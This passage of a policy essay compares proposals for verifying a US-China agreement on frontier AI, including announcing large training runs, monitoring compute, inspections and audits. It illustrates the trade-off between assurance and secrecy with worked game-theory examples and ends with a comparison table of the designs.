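CAISI, the American testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to develop the checks. It would coordinate shared testbeds for hardware, prize competitions and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. CAISI would need at least $84 million a year. American intelligence agencies would also improve their methods for monitoring foreign computing power, which do not need any foreign government's permission. To protect secrets, the US government would agree security guidelines for model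 weights and test them in a government facility. The guidelines would not be binding, so a country that ignored them would face political complaints instead of a penalty.

The IFP package passes the authority and disclosure tests easily, because it creates no global body and the research needs no foreign visitors. The equality test is harder to pass, because IFP also recommends stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give Washington more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. That is a coherent strategy for the United States, but a Chinese official would see that the same document proposes both writing guidelines with China and keeping China behind.

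Countries with their own AI institutes would gain something from the joint technical work IFP proposes, but a country like Zambia, which wants affordable models and training, would gain much less.

### Announcing large training runs

A duty to announce large training runs would be far less restrictive than a ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through an agreement between the United States and China under which a developer could train a model of any size, provided its country declared the run in advance and allowed monitoring. Both countries would accept this because they want to avoid surprises. Daley offers the agreement as a way to study the problem, not as a treaty ready to sign.

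Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a Chinese developer plans a run twice that size.

1. The developer tells the Chinese government, which declares the run to a secretariat that the two countries govern jointly.
2. The data centre sends the secretariat records of chip use that nobody can secretly alter.
3. The secretariat compares the records with the declaration and an inventory of chips.
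4. If they don't match, it asks for managed access to the site.
5. If it finds a breach, the parties apply consequences they agreed in advance, such as tougher inspections or a suspension of market access.

If the secretariat discovers a secret training run after someone has trained and copied the model, it is too late to warn the other country. Daley therefore wants records kept during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

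#### How assurance leads to more doubt

Suppose the Chinese site has 50,000 chips like those in the worked example. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations a month. To protect the developer's secrets, Beijing reports only monthly totals, and says that half the operations went to the declared run and half to answering customers' questions. If the second half went to a hidden training run instead, that run would pass the threshold in under four months.

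Washington might ask for daily records and network traffic to rule this out. But that data might also reveal when the developer's next model is due, so Beijing sends less of it, which leaves Washington with more doubt.

Politicians can then use the doubt. A senator who never wanted the agreement could point to the missing data and call it unverifiable. The administration might demand more intrusive checks to win the vote, which would make Beijing more worried about spying. Daley's central argument is that more assurance exposes more information, limits on exposure leave doubt, and doubt leads to demands for more assurance.

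He gives the Cold War example of muffling a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a complete test ban could assume it was easy, while supporters could stress the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. AI negotiators would face a similar dispute about how large an undeclared run the system must detect, and how quickly.

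### Narrow claims and jointly built tools

The most promising reply is that inspectors don't need to see everything a data centre does. In the example, the United States wants to know whether any undeclared job used more than 10^26 operations. A device that both countries had built and examined could read the detailed records inside the building, report yes or no, and then delete the records. The United States would get its answer without receiving the schedule of experiments.

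Daley wants designers to measure how much such answers reveal when someone asks repeatedly or combines them with other data. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which are far short of a whole monitoring system. Intelligence agencies could still compare the answers with satellite photographs and hiring records.

Joint testing could also make doubts about verification harder to exploit politically. If Chinese and American engineers had already tried to hide a run from the device and published how often they succeeded, the senator would have to dispute a measured detection rate. Daley would require disclosed funding and independent replication, but would let a trusted panel keep the most sensitive methods secret. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban spent two decades on this kind of work. Daley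 thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. IFP's testbeds could support these exercises.

He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. That seems right, because some exposure will remain and a government that wants to reject an agreement will always be able to find a reason.

Other researchers would accept much more exposure to start sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. This would probably catch more violations than any meter, and it would not have to wait for new devices. But it fails the disclosure test more clearly than any other design, because an inspector who can read a company's code can learn how to copy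 its work.

A working paper by more than two dozen researchers, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, calls for a pause of about ten years in training new frontier models, enforced through hardware. Factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few chip factories, so developers might have to reveal less. Someone would still have to deal with the training chips already in use, and China could again object to a pause that began while the United States was ahead.

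### Why a confident leader might stay out

A state that expects to do better without an agreement won't join one, even if inspections are perfect. For example, two states can either race or both accept monitored limits. The numbers in this example are invented, and higher is better.

| | If the lead lasts | If the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Leader 5, follower 0 | 1 each |
| Both accept limits | 3 each | 3 each |

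The follower prefers the limits either way. The leader's choice depends on how likely it thinks its lead is to last. If it puts the chance at 80%, racing is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so it refuses the limits, which are worth 3. At 20%, racing is worth 1.8, so it accepts them. The two options are equal at 50%.

Now suppose inspections would reveal some of the leader's methods, a loss it values at 1. The limits are then worth only 2 to the leader, so it refuses them whenever it thinks the chance of a lasting lead is above 25%. More intrusive inspections can therefore lead the state whose participation matters most to refuse.

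The danger of racing has the opposite effect. If accidents lowered the value of racing by 2 for both states, the leader would accept limits that exposed nothing unless it were certain of winning. This is roughly why Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. Trump, who mocks such warnings, would expect much less harm from accidents, and each side could be reasoning correctly from its own estimates.

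A one-year lead could grow or shrink. It might grow if AI began to speed up AI research, but the evidence on that is mixed. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest faster growth in capabilities since its Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race is, partly because it preserves the existing balance of power. If Chinese developers narrowed the gap, Washington might become more willing to negotiate.

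The example also assumes that nobody cheats. Suppose instead that one state could secretly race while the other kept to the limits, getting 4 and leaving the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the model used in RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose also that neither state expects a lasting lead, and that catching a cheat sends both back to racing, for 1 each. A state then does better by keeping to the limits whenever the chance of getting caught is above one in three. The checks can therefore prevent cheating even if they miss some violations, provided they catch the rest in time.

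An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Neither hunter gains by abandoning the other, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other will turn up. If that is the better comparison, a modest exchange of information could achieve a lot, though it would not persuade a state that expected to get the same benefits without cooperating.

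#### Mutual restraint as self-interest

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, a legal commentary (Martin and Kelly, 2026), makes the stronger argument that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the example above, this is true if racing is dangerous enough or the lead is likely to disappear. An administration that rejects both premises would be hard to convince.

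*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

National regulators could enforce limits of this kind, which would suit Washington better than a global body. How well such a system protected secrets would depend on how much the auditors disclosed. If they told the other country only whether a developer had passed, they would reveal little, but that country would have to trust them. Sharing their evidence would reduce the need for trust but reveal more. Both countries would also need to agree beforehand on the consequences of a failed audit, or the offender could dispute the result and carry on.

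### The designs compared

None of the designs clearly passes all four tests. The agreement on announcing training runs comes closest for the United States and China, since it leaves both free to keep developing and gives them identical duties. Its main weakness is that it offers other countries little. The two powers could offer them, for example, reliable use of frontier models in return for declaring large data centres. Even then, an American president who expected a lasting lead would have little reason to sign.

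| Design | Authority | Disclosure | Equality | Benefit for other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model treaty by Scher and colleagues | Fails: a coalition approves mid-sized training runs | Fails: ends the US lead and may leak secrets | Partly: same limits, but two countries govern at first | Partly: existing AI, and infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Plan A, by the AI Futures Project | Fails: a joint regulator | Fails: all AI research becomes public | Passes: other developers catch up | Mostly passes: more countries could reach the frontier |
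| Audited restraint, by Martin and Kelly | Passes if national bodies enforce it | Depends on what auditors share | Passes if the limits are equally strict | Indirect: fewer accidents |
| Preparatory measures, by the Institute for Progress | Passes | Passes | Fails: extends the US lead | Partly: joint work for countries with AI institutes |
| Announcing large runs, by Daley | Mostly passes: national law binds developers | Uncertain: depends on untested tools | Passes | Indirect: less risk of surprise between the two powers |
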